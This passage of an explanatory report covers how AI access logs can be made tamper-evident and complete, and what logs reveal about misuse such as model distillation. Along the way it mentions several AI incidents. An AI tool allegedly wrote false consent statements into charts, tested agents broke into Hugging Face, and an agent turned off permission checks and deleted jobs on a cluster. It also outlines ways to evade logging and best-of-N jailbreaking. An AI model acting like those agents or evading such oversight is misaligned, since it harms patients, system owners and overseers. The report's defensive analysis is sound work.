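1. Hash each entry, giving h₁ to h₈.
2. Hash the results in pairs: h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), and likewise h₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈.
3. Pair those: h₁₋₄ = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄) and h₅₋₈ = H(h₅₆ ‖ h₇₈).
4. Hash the last pair to get the *root*, R₈ = H(h₁₋₄ ‖ h₅₋₈).

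To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the clinic gives the hospital the entry and the hashes h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₋₈. The hospital hashes entry 3, then combines the result with h₄ to get h₃₄, h₃₄ with h₁₂ to get h₁₋₄, and h₁₋₄ with h₅₋₈. If the final hash equals a root that the hospital already trusts, entry 3 was in the log when the clinic computed that root. To pass off a different entry, the clinic would have to find one that led to the same hashes, which is infeasible with a modern hash function. The hospital learns nothing about the other seven entries except these three hashes.

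Each added level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold, so a proof for a log of n entries needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ hashes, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Twenty levels hold 1,048,576 entries, so the clinic needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each, to prove that one entry among 1,000,000 is present. If the log grew to 2,000,000 entries, the proof would need one more hash.

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) developed a version of this tree, called a history tree, for logs that keep growing. In their presentation, they reported speeds above 1,750 new events and 8,000 audits a second. Even on 2009 hardware, that would have been more than enough for the 200 requests a second from the clinic and its hospital group.

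### Growing logs and outside witnesses

The root changes whenever the clinic adds an entry. A *consistency proof* shows that a newer log still contains everything in the older one, in the same order. Suppose the hospital saved the root when the log had four entries. That root, R₄, is the same hash as h₁₋₄ in the larger tree. When the log reaches eight entries, the clinic supplies h₅₋₈, and the hospital checks that:

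R₈ = H(R₄ ‖ h₅₋₈)

If someone had changed, removed or reordered any of the first four entries, the clinic couldn't produce a hash that passed this check. Logs whose sizes don't divide as evenly need more hashes, but the number still grows only logarithmically with the log's size.

These proofs work only if the hospital saved R₄. If only the clinic keeps old roots, it can rebuild the tree from altered entries and present the new root as the original. Crosby and Wallach therefore assume that the logger is untrusted and have several auditors challenge it to prove that recorded events are still present and that the log is consistent with its earlier state.

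Auditors need to compare results with each other, because the clinic could keep two versions of the log and show one to the hospital and the other to a regulator. Each version would pass every consistency proof against its own earlier roots. The hospital and the regulator would detect the deception only if they compared their roots for the same number of entries and found that they differed.

An outside *witness* can do this comparison routinely. It stores the last root it approved and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Anyone who receives a root from the clinic can insist on the witness's signature. The witness doesn't need to read any entries, so a small clinic could ask its accountant or a neighbouring hospital to be the witness. The clinic could still defeat this check by persuading the witness to sign two versions of the log, which is a reason to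 use more than one witness.

The interval between signatures also determines which entries are exposed. If the witness signs a root every hour, an administrator can change entries made since the last signature, then build the next root from the altered entries. Crosby and Wallach state the same limit in their threat model. The log protects only events recorded before the logger becomes dishonest, and the auditors may not know when that happened.

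If a witness signed the log's root at noon, and an entry has a valid proof against that root, then the entry was in the log at noon in exactly that form. The proof doesn't show that the entry was true. If the AI tool at Sharp HealthCare did insert false statements of consent into patients' charts, as the lawsuit alleges, a Merkle tree would have preserved those statements unchanged. The proofs also don't reveal requests that were never logged.

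### Copilot's missing files

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read an organisation's documents. When it summarises a file, the audit log normally records that it opened the file for the user. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that on 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, who was testing a product that relied on the log, found that this record was sometimes missing. He could also keep the access out of the log by asking Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it.

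*Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) reports that in such cases the audit log had an event for the conversation, but the event didn't include the file's name. This is more exact than Korman's description of the log as empty. Someone who only counted entries would have found nothing wrong. An investigator also had no second entry to compare with the first, because Copilot's reading of a file, by design, doesn't appear among the ordinary file-access events.

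Michael Bargury, a founder of an AI start-up, had described the flaw at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, before Korman reported it, according to heise online's *AI assistant*. Korman saw Copilot's behaviour change within a week of his report, and Microsoft told him that the full fix would arrive on 17 August 2025. Office 365 for IT Pros repeated the test afterwards, asking for a summary with no link or reference, and the audit record listed the files.

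In correspondence with Korman, Microsoft rated the problem "important" and declined to issue a CVE number, the public identifier for a security flaw, because the fix reached customers automatically and the rating fell below "critical". According to Pistachio, Microsoft also said it had no plans to tell customers. Its reasoning makes sense for a flaw whose effects end with the update, but this update couldn't restore file names missing from earlier entries. A hospital that had used the log to rule out improper access in 2024 would have had good reason to check again. It isn't known how many organisations' logs have such gaps.

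A second case involved Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. In August 2025, Knowles found that four administrative actions left no audit event, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged (*Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, 2026). The actions were removing an agent's sign-in requirement, turning off its conversation log, sharing the agent and publishing a new version. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have opened it to anonymous users, turned off its conversation log and extracted its data without leaving a record of the changes or the conversations.

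Microsoft fixed the logging of all four events by October 2025. In November, Knowles's team at the security company Datadog found that two of them no longer appeared reliably in the log. Microsoft developed another fix, but the problem continued, and in March 2026 its engineers said they couldn't reproduce it. A log that passed a completeness test in October could therefore have failed the same test a month later.

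### Looking for entries that should exist

Knowles used a simple test that most organisations could copy. Her team performed actions that should each have produced a log entry, waited 24 hours for slow entries to arrive, and checked the log for each one. The clinic could have a test account request a summary every day and check that the log entry appears with every field filled in.

Repeating the test makes a rare fault easier to find. If a server fails to log a fraction p of requests at random, the chance that k test requests include at least one missing entry is:

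1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 1% of log entries are missing, 300 test requests have about a 95% chance of revealing at least one missing entry. This calculation doesn't hold if the kind of request affects whether it is logged, so the tests need to vary in wording and in the tools they use. A dishonest operator could also recognise the test account and log its requests faithfully.

*Sequence numbers* reveal some losses without any tests. The gateway numbers each request on arrival, before sending it to the model. If the log has entries 48,213 and 48,215 but no 48,214, an entry is missing. A request that bypasses the gateway gets no number, so it leaves no gap. Deleting the newest entries also leaves no gap, and the loss goes undetected unless a witness has recorded how many entries there were.

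The clinic can compare its log with the provider's bill to find requests that bypassed the gateway. Suppose the log entries for one month add up to 5.9 million tokens (the small pieces of text by which providers usually charge), but the provider bills the clinic for 6.2 million. The extra 300,000 may come from retries, or someone may have used the clinic's key directly. The clinic's total has to include reasoning tokens, which the model produces before its visible answer, because providers count them too. Matching totals don't prove that the log is complete, since one error can offset another.

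A bill is weaker evidence against the provider itself. In the usage accounting that Ansari describes, the server creates one record for each request, and copies go to the caller, the billing system and the request log. Comparing the three copies could reveal that somebody later deleted one. But if the server never created the record, there would be no copies to compare, and this check would not reveal the omission.

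The clinic could also have the gateway send each answer with a *receipt*, a signed message containing the log entry's number and hash. Anyone with the receipt could later demand proof that the entry is in the log. If the clinic couldn't provide that proof, the signed receipt would be evidence against it. Receipts work poorly for detecting secret misuse, because a contractor who wants to hide a request has no reason to keep the receipt or report a missing one.

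Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, deals with a similar problem. Nordberg noted in *Auditable logs?* (2014), a post to a cryptography mailing list, that it uses the kind of tree Crosby and Wallach described. Major browsers enforce logging, which the tree itself does not do, by rejecting certificates without signed evidence that they were logged. A hospital could do the same for the clinic by refusing any summary that comes without a receipt. The contractor would then have to log the request to get the summary accepted, but an unlogged request for some other purpose would still go unnoticed.

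### Servers that prove they keep a log

All these tests check for signs of a missing entry. A provider could instead offer evidence that its server can't answer a request without logging it. The server would run in a trusted execution environment, and attestation would show that its software releases an answer only after recording the request.

Ansari assesses this and several other ways to monitor model use. His ratings describe how close the underlying technology is to use, and the last column below applies each method to missing entries:

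| Method | Ansari's rating | Help in finding missing entries |
|---|---|---|
| Token counts for each request | Currently deployable | Allows a comparison between the gateway's log and the bill |
| The region that served each request | Currently deployable | May reveal use through an unexpected region, but doesn't identify the physical machine |
| A record of which parts of the model each request activated | Near-term | Could give a separate trace of the work done, but no provider he examined makes it available |
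| Energy used by each request | Speculative | Could expose computation with no matching entry, if anyone offered it |
| Attested servers | Near-term | Evidence that one server runs software that logs every request |
| A mathematical proof that a stated model produced an answer | Requires research | None for a request whose answer comes without a proof |

"Near-term" means roughly two or three years. As of May 2026, Google sold isolated computing environments and attestation as part of its cloud, and Nvidia documented similar protection for its H100 and B200 processors. But at that time, none of the four providers Ansari studied offered attested answers through its model API. He attributes this to the providers' product decisions, because the technology already exists.

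He also judges attestation fully adequate in only two of his twelve combinations of adversary and capability, and partly adequate in six. No method in his study is adequate against a provider or deployer with the resources of a state. The ratings are largely one person's judgment. A second rater assessed seven of the twenty methods and gave exactly the same ratings for five.

Attestation also covers only the server that provides it. A provider could run a logged copy of the model for customers and an unlogged copy for its own staff. To rule out an unlogged copy, the provider would need to release the key that decrypts the weights only to attested servers, which is an engineering problem. It would also need to show that no unencrypted copy of the weights existed elsewhere, which is very hard to prove.

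### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the systems once they are in use.

Article 12 lists specific log fields only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Those logs must include when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the article doesn't expressly require logs to record which account made each request or to be protected against tampering. A plain text file that an administrator can edit might therefore satisfy its wording.

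Two other articles of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act set retention periods. The original wording of Article 19 requires providers to keep logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial services law requires.

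The amendment of July 2026 postponed these duties. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives the following dates:

| System | When the logging duties apply |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use (Annex III), for example in hiring | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk as part of a regulated product (Annex I), for example a medical device | From 2 August 2028 |
| Already on the market or in use before the relevant date | Only if its design changes significantly after that date |
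| Already on the market or in use, and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 in any case |

Whether the Act would cover a clinic's agent in the EU depends on the agent's intended purpose. An agent that decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first would probably count as high-risk, but one that only summarises letters may well not.

A deployer that does have these duties can't assume its provider will keep the records long enough. Ansari reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. Anthropic lets organisations export an audit log of the previous 180 days. Six calendar months last 181 to 184 days, so a deployer that exported the log only once every six months would lose up to four days of entries each time.

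## What can access logs reveal, and what can they not?

Suppose the clinic has a complete, unaltered log, and it contains a request from the contractor's account on day 43. The contract ended on day 40, so the clinic can establish from the two dates that somebody used the account after access should have stopped. The clinic can't tell from the entry whether the contractor, a colleague or a thief sent the request, or why they wanted the summary.

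Providers have to answer the same kinds of questions about millions of accounts. They have had the most success detecting misuse that takes an enormous number of requests, because it leaves a pattern visible only across many log entries.

### Campaigns to copy models

Distillation requires a large number of answers from the model being copied, and each answer can leave a log entry. In February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all described distillation campaigns.

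*GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini write out its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. Google inferred from the wide range of questions that the aim was to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the campaign in real time, but it doesn't name a culprit or say how many accounts took part.

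Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek, the Chinese company that makes the R1 model, of using new, disguised methods to get past OpenAI's defences. OpenAI made the accusation in a memo of 12 February to the US House of Representatives' committee on China. Just Security quotes a passage saying that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect answers automatically and used disguised third-party routers to get around OpenAI's restrictions. Mahmood's written testimony to the same committee quotes the memo's description of "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines".

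Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer, to three Chinese laboratories: over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The requests came through about 24,000 accounts that Anthropic calls fraudulent. Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China.

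A single request revealed little. Anthropic's example, which approximates the real prompts, is an instruction to Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Many real analysts might write the same thing. The pattern appears only when variations of the prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

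Anthropic also looked for things the accounts had in common. The accounts it attributes to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic compared network addresses and metadata, which is the information sent with a request other than its text. It says the metadata led it to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It checked the timing of MiniMax's traffic against the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours.

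An ordinary business can produce several of these signals. The clinic's nurses, for example, share a network address and a payment card, and all send the same instruction to summarise a letter. The argument for coordinated copying depends on the signals appearing together, and especially on false identities and volumes that no clinic would need.

### Later and larger counts

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes further campaigns and gives totals for five laboratories. The daily averages below are those totals divided by 92, assuming that "between May and July" means all of May, June and July.

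| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

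The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor guide to which laboratory copied most. Moonshot's total was nearly twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's.

A count also depends on when the provider makes it. Lawfare describes an earlier letter in which Anthropic told US lawmakers that an Alibaba campaign between 22 April and 5 June involved 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts, or about 640,000 exchanges a day. The September total implies well over twice that rate for a partly overlapping period. Alibaba's traffic may have grown over the summer, or Anthropic may have later linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. Anthropic's published figures are compatible with either explanation.

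### What rests on the company's word

Anthropic can count the requests in its own logs, so there is little reason to doubt the rough total it reports. It has to infer who sent them and why. It states these attributions with high confidence, but neither of its accounts of the copying includes the log entries or metadata an outsider would need to check them. For an unrelated fraud case in the September report, Anthropic does list domain names and a network address that other investigators can look up.

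Anthropic isn't disinterested either, since it competes with these laboratories and used the campaigns in its February announcement to argue for export controls. Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to requests for comment.

In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also accused Chinese companies of copying American models. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* lists the six companies they named, five of which are among the seven in Anthropic's September report. The agencies said that the campaigns went back to at least late 2024 and that the Chinese government was probably aware of them. The advisory makes the general accusation more credible, though the agencies may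 have relied partly on evidence from the American companies that had already made it. China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*.

It is even harder to tell from a log how much the copying helped. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company could not quantify them precisely. The provider's log records the answers it sent, but finding out what a rival's model learned from them would require the rival's training records or at least careful tests of the finished model.

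### Reconstruction and delay

Records that include content can be very informative after an incident. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, later reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Investigators could reach those figures because the message records survived. A log with only the account, time and model for each request would have shown a busy evaluation, but not that the agents were communicating.

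A log can hold evidence for weeks before anybody acts on it. In August 2026, OpenAI learned that a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, had been accessed on 18 June. It reported the access to the government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. Depending on the day in August, OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to learn of the access and another 10 to 40 days to report it.

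Faster logging would hardly have shortened that delay, since most systems write an entry within seconds. An organisation needs a person or program to check the entries, and it needs to decide in advance whom to tell. It also has to keep the entries long enough. A log that deletes its entries after 30 days would have lost those for 18 June by the start of August.

A provider can't take back answers it has already sent, so a copying campaign collects more of them each day the provider waits to stop it. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At that rate, a provider that took a week to confirm its suspicions would send about 20 million more answers. It could act sooner on weaker evidence, but it would then cut off more innocent customers.

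### Why most alarms can be wrong

Imagine a provider with 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 misuse the model. It has a detector that catches 95% of the misusing accounts and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. The detector sounds excellent, but most of its alarms are false:

misusing accounts flagged = 0.95 × 1,000 = 950

other accounts flagged = 0.001 × 9,999,000 = 9,999

share of flags that are right = 950 ÷ (950 + 9,999) ≈ 9%

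False alarms outnumber true ones by more than ten to one because there are almost 10,000 innocent customers for every misuser. If the provider closed every flagged account, it would stop 950 misusers and cut off 9,999 other customers. If a person spent ten minutes reviewing each flag, the work would take about 1,800 hours.

A second signal helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Suppose the detector looks at traffic, and the provider also checks whether an account shares a payment card with many apparently unrelated accounts. The payment check catches 80% of misusing accounts and wrongly picks out 1% of the others. The provider could combine the two in several ways:

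| Rule for flagging an account | Misusing accounts flagged | Other accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The traffic detector alone | 950 | 9,999 | 9% |
| Both signals, if independent | 760 | About 100 | 88% |
| Both signals, if half of the traffic detector's false alarms also fail the payment check | 760 | About 5,000 | 13% |
| Either signal, if independent | 990 | About 110,000 | 0.9% |

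Requiring both signals raises the share of correct flags from 9% to 88%, but it misses 240 misusing accounts instead of 50. The third row shows that the payment check adds very little when the two signals aren't independent. For example, a large company may send heavy, repetitive traffic and also pay for all its staff with one card, so the same innocent fact triggers both signals. The last row shows why it is unwise to keep adding detectors and act whenever any of them fires.

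The same calculation helps explain why providers have done well against mass copying. If 24,000 of the 10 million accounts belonged to copying campaigns, the traffic detector alone would be right about 70% of the time when it flagged an account. The same detector would be right more often because it would have more such accounts to find. Once investigators have identified one account, shared payments and timing can also lead them to others.

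False-alarm rates also depend on whether the provider counts requests or accounts. Anthropic said in October 2026 that its classifiers could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases, according to EconoTimes. That rate is per request, and one account may send thousands. If the classifiers wrongly blocked exactly 0.1% of harmless requests at random, an account that sent 1,000 of them would have a 63% chance of at least one wrong block (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A provider that treated a single block as proof of misuse would therefore wrongly suspect most harmless customers who sent that many requests.

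The provider's response to a flag matters as much as the detector's accuracy. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. An honest customer who is wrongly flagged can then spend a few minutes on verification instead of losing the account, and the result gives the provider a further signal. Verification is still imperfect, because some honest people will refuse to send a passport and some dishonest people will use someone else's.

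### The person behind an account

One account that Anthropic investigated had sent tens of thousands of messages in a matter of days. It was a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, though it looked like one very busy user. One customer had used it for about an hour to draft a grant application for virus research at a state-associated laboratory. An investigator who read the log as the work of one person would have attributed all the other customers' requests to that researcher.

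Metadata may narrow the search, as it did for the DeepSeek researchers, but the case is stronger when the metadata agrees with something the user couldn't easily control, because anyone can copy a name from a public profile. Similarly, a contractor's name on the clinic's account shows only whom the clinic meant to use it. The people in the Discord group who reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access would have appeared under the contractor's account.

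Closing an account also does little to stop the person behind it. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts of a platform that gave life-science researchers in unsupported regions hidden access to Claude. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using new subscriptions under new identities.

### Valid keys in the wrong hands

When someone uses a stolen key, the log correctly records which key was used but misleads readers about who used it. In another of Anthropic's cases, criminals it suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters group stole AI keys during their attacks on other organisations. They used one of the keys for about three weeks, and in that time they broke into a French retail chain, among other things. The log attributed their requests to the key's rightful owner.

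The provider had good reason to trust each request on its own, because the key was genuine. It might notice a new network address, activity at unusual hours or a sudden change from ordinary programming to attacks, but each of these can have an innocent explanation. An employee may travel, and a security team that buys access for ordinary programming may later use it to test the company's defences.

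The owner has a record of what its own staff did, which the provider lacks. The clinic could check the provider's log for entries missing from the gateway's log, much as it compares its totals with the provider's bill. It would have to check more often than every three weeks to catch a thief like this one in time.

### Purpose

Even a log with the full text of every conversation may not show what the conversations are for. Anthropic found a Chinese app studio that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on a network of dating apps. In two weeks of April 2026, these personas wrote about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 people. The instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion or role-playing app, where users know they are talking to a machine. But the studio advertised its service as fully human. The deception was not visible in any exchange,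 so an investigator had to look at the apps to discover it.

Sometimes even the user may not have settled on a purpose. Two researchers Anthropic investigated were using Claude to design new versions of toxins, mostly with medical aims. The same work could produce painkillers or poisons. Anthropic concluded that it can't reliably identify a user's intent in such technical fields. It banned both researchers for using Claude from unsupported regions, a violation it could act on without determining their intent.

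Even when the users are known, it is still hard to tell what their requests are for. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. An alarm that treated every request from those institutions as an attempt to build a weapon would usually have been wrong.

Better monitoring can't completely solve the problem. Theorists have proved that, for some learning tasks and under standard cryptographic assumptions, a user can choose queries that hide what they are learning, even from an observer who sees every question and answer.

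The clinic could still use its log to spot unusual activity. If the contractor requested 400 summaries on a day when the hospital had referred 30 patients, the practice manager would have good reason to ask why. The contractor might be selling the summaries, or a faulty agent might have repeated its work.

### Activity spread over accounts and providers

A limit on requests per account does little against somebody with many accounts. If a campaign needs V requests a day and the provider investigates any account that sends more than L, the campaign can stay below the limit with V ÷ L accounts. Anthropic's figures give an idea of what this looks like in practice, if each laboratory spread its requests evenly:

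| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million in a day | More than 3,500 | About 860 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 in 20 days | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, one operation | Almost 300,000 in ten days | 5,380 | Under 6 |

Many honest programmers send more than 13 requests a day. A provider that looked only at individual accounts would probably have overlooked the Moonshot and Xiaomi accounts. An agent doing legitimate work could also easily exceed Alibaba's 860 requests a day.

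Linking accounts also introduces errors. Proxy networks resell access while hiding who is using it. Anthropic describes one that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests used for copying with those of unrelated customers. Some accounts in the pools that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An investigator who attributed a whole pool to one company would therefore overstate that company's use and miss the others'.

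Other campaigns use several providers at once. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, another company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model to edit pictures. According to Anthropic, Zhipu directed one campaign at another American company's top model and used Claude mainly to grade the answers. Anthropic's log would have contained many grading requests, while the other company's would have contained many problem-solving requests. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the US agencies also described systems that route requests across different accounts and platforms.

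Providers can fill some of these gaps by exchanging technical details. Anthropic says that other companies' observations confirmed some of its February attributions. This works best for details that stay the same across providers, such as a network address, and is much less useful when a user buys a separate identity for each service.

### What happens to an answer afterwards

A provider's log normally ends when the answer leaves its server. According to Anthropic, SenseTime, another Chinese company, trained models partly on conversations with Claude bought from data vendors. Intermediaries had recorded these conversations while passing them between Claude and its users. The users may have been asking for ordinary things, such as help with homework, so their requests need not have looked suspicious. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation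 attacks* (2026) likewise notes that purchased logs from legitimate accounts make copying hard to stop entirely.

Anthropic also accuses Moonshot of secretly forwarding its own customers' requests to Claude and presenting Claude's answers as those of Moonshot's Kimi model. The text of the requests could well show that they came from Kimi's customers. Showing that those customers then received Claude's answers also requires evidence about Moonshot's service, and Anthropic hasn't explained exactly how it established this. Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers about the forwarding.

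Users sometimes reveal what they are doing with a model's earlier answers by asking the model to help with that work. SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. A careful company would do that work elsewhere, so a provider that relied on such disclosures would mostly catch careless companies.

### Routes that leave little or no record

The hidden platform for life-science researchers sent its requests through a *zero data retention* service, which means the provider doesn't keep the text of prompts and answers after it replies. A provider may still have metadata for such requests, but it can't later read what somebody asked.

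Anthropic found the platform anyway, after a safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The platform's developers had also used Claude to build it through ordinary accounts, where they described their customers. If they had written their software without Claude's help, Anthropic would have had much less to investigate. Even after the bans, the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention.

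The platform also sent a competitor's model some requests that Claude would refuse. These requests might appear in the competitor's log but not in Anthropic's. Requests to a model running on the user's own computer might appear in no log unless the user kept one.

### What "no evidence of misuse" means

After an incident, organisations often announce that they have found no evidence of misuse. How reassuring this is depends on whether misuse would have left evidence where they looked. Let p be the probability of misuse before the search, c the chance that misuse would have produced an entry in the logs, and d the chance that an investigator would recognise that entry. If the search finds nothing, and would also find nothing in an innocent case, the probability becomes:

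p(1 − cd) ÷ [p(1 − cd) + (1 − p)]

Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 20% chance that the contractor misused its patients' letters. The clinic's logs cover 95% of the ways this could have happened, and an investigator would recognise 90% of the relevant entries. If the clinic then finds nothing, the probability falls from 20% to about 3.5%. If the logs cover only 30% of the ways, it falls to about 15%. The clinic could report that it found nothing in both cases, although the search with poor coverage gives the hospital very little evidence.

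Anthropic's statement about Xiaomi is a fairly careful example. Anthropic says it has no indication that the conversations Xiaomi sent to Claude contained American users' data, but adds that many of them came through services commonly used in the United States and Europe, so Americans' data might well be there. Without the second point, the statement would have been just as true but much more reassuring.

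A fall in detections is also ambiguous. EconoTimes reports that, according to Anthropic's early results, new safeguards cut the data copiers could collect by 90% to 99%. The safeguards may well work, but Anthropic can directly measure only the copying it recognises. Its count would also fall if some laboratories switched to methods it doesn't recognise, or bought transcripts from others. To separate these explanations, Anthropic could secretly run its own copying campaigns, using varied methods, and see what proportion its monitoring staff detected.

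A useful statement would name the logs searched, the dates covered and any records that are missing. The clinic might write: "We searched the gateway and document store logs for days 1 to 45 and found no request for this patient's letter from the contractor's account. We have no records from the contractor's laptop." The hospital would then know what it still had to ask the contractor.

### Evidence to look for beyond the log

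The table assumes a log that is complete for the routes it covers and that nobody has altered.

| Question | What a log can answer | What further evidence is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone use the account after access should have ended? | Whether and when it sent requests through the logged routes | The end date in the grant, and logs from every other service that accepted the credentials |
| Who sent the request? | The account, key, agent and perhaps the network address | Sign-in and device records, work schedules, and what the account holder says |
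| Did a thief use the key? | A change in location, hours or kind of work | The owner's own record of its requests, and traces of the theft |
| What was the request for? | Its text, if the log keeps it, and how it fits with other requests | The contract, the product or project it served, and interviews |
| Did several accounts act together? | Shared timing, wording and network addresses | Payment and registration records, and information from other providers |
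| Did a rival copy the model? | How many answers it collected, and of what kind | The rival's training data and records, or tests of its model |
| What happened to the answer? | When the server sent it, and to which account | The recipient's files, and logs from the services that handled it next |
| Did any misuse take place? | Whether a search of particular logs and dates found signs of it | Tests of how much the logs cover, and of how often investigators recognise planted cases |

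## Who should be able to read the logs, and what does that cost in privacy?

The clinic's log holds only a hash of each referral letter, so a thief who copied it would learn who had used the model and when, but very little about the patients. The provider's log may hold the letters themselves. That text is often the best evidence of what somebody was doing with a model, but it is also usually the most private thing in the log, and each extra person who can read it makes a leak more likely.

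The clinic would probably do best to have software check the text and its own staff investigate whatever the software flags, while the provider receives only an alert. By November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both offered some business customers something close to this, after a dispute about who should hold the text.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Some businesses have zero data retention contracts, under which providers don't keep their text. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* pointed out that this overrode existing zero-retention agreements for the new models, with no way to opt out. A business that objected could only stay on older models.

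Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies retention on the grounds that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. If each variation has an independent 0.5% chance, 500 of them have a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰). A filter can't link those 500 requests to the same source if it discards each one after checking it.

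Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also covers stolen keys. According to a security researcher's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic caught several attacks on its customers only by examining many requests together.

Two of Anthropic's mishaps in that report also support keeping records. In one, an employee's agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computer cluster. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because nobody was logging that employee's use. In the other, a setting turned off both the biological-misuse filters for outside contractors and the record of what those filters would have flagged, for eleven months. Anthropic had kept transcripts, so it could later run a newer classifier over them. The classifier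 flagged 62, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them, apart from deliberate safety tests.

The effect of the 30-day rule itself is less clear. In the hacking cases that Anthropic published in September, the attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which the rule doesn't cover. Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. Stronger safeguards may have kept attackers away from those models, or Anthropic may have missed some attacks.

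Anthropic also hasn't explained why it needs 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that the company argues only for a "meaningful period of time". A patient attacker could defeat a 30-day window too, by sending one request every ten days so that the log held only about three at any moment. Keeping logs longer also leaves more to steal. If the clinic sends 200 letters a day, a 30-day log holds 6,000 and a seven-day log holds 1,400.

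In the August report, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the questions.

### What customers, critics and the law ask for

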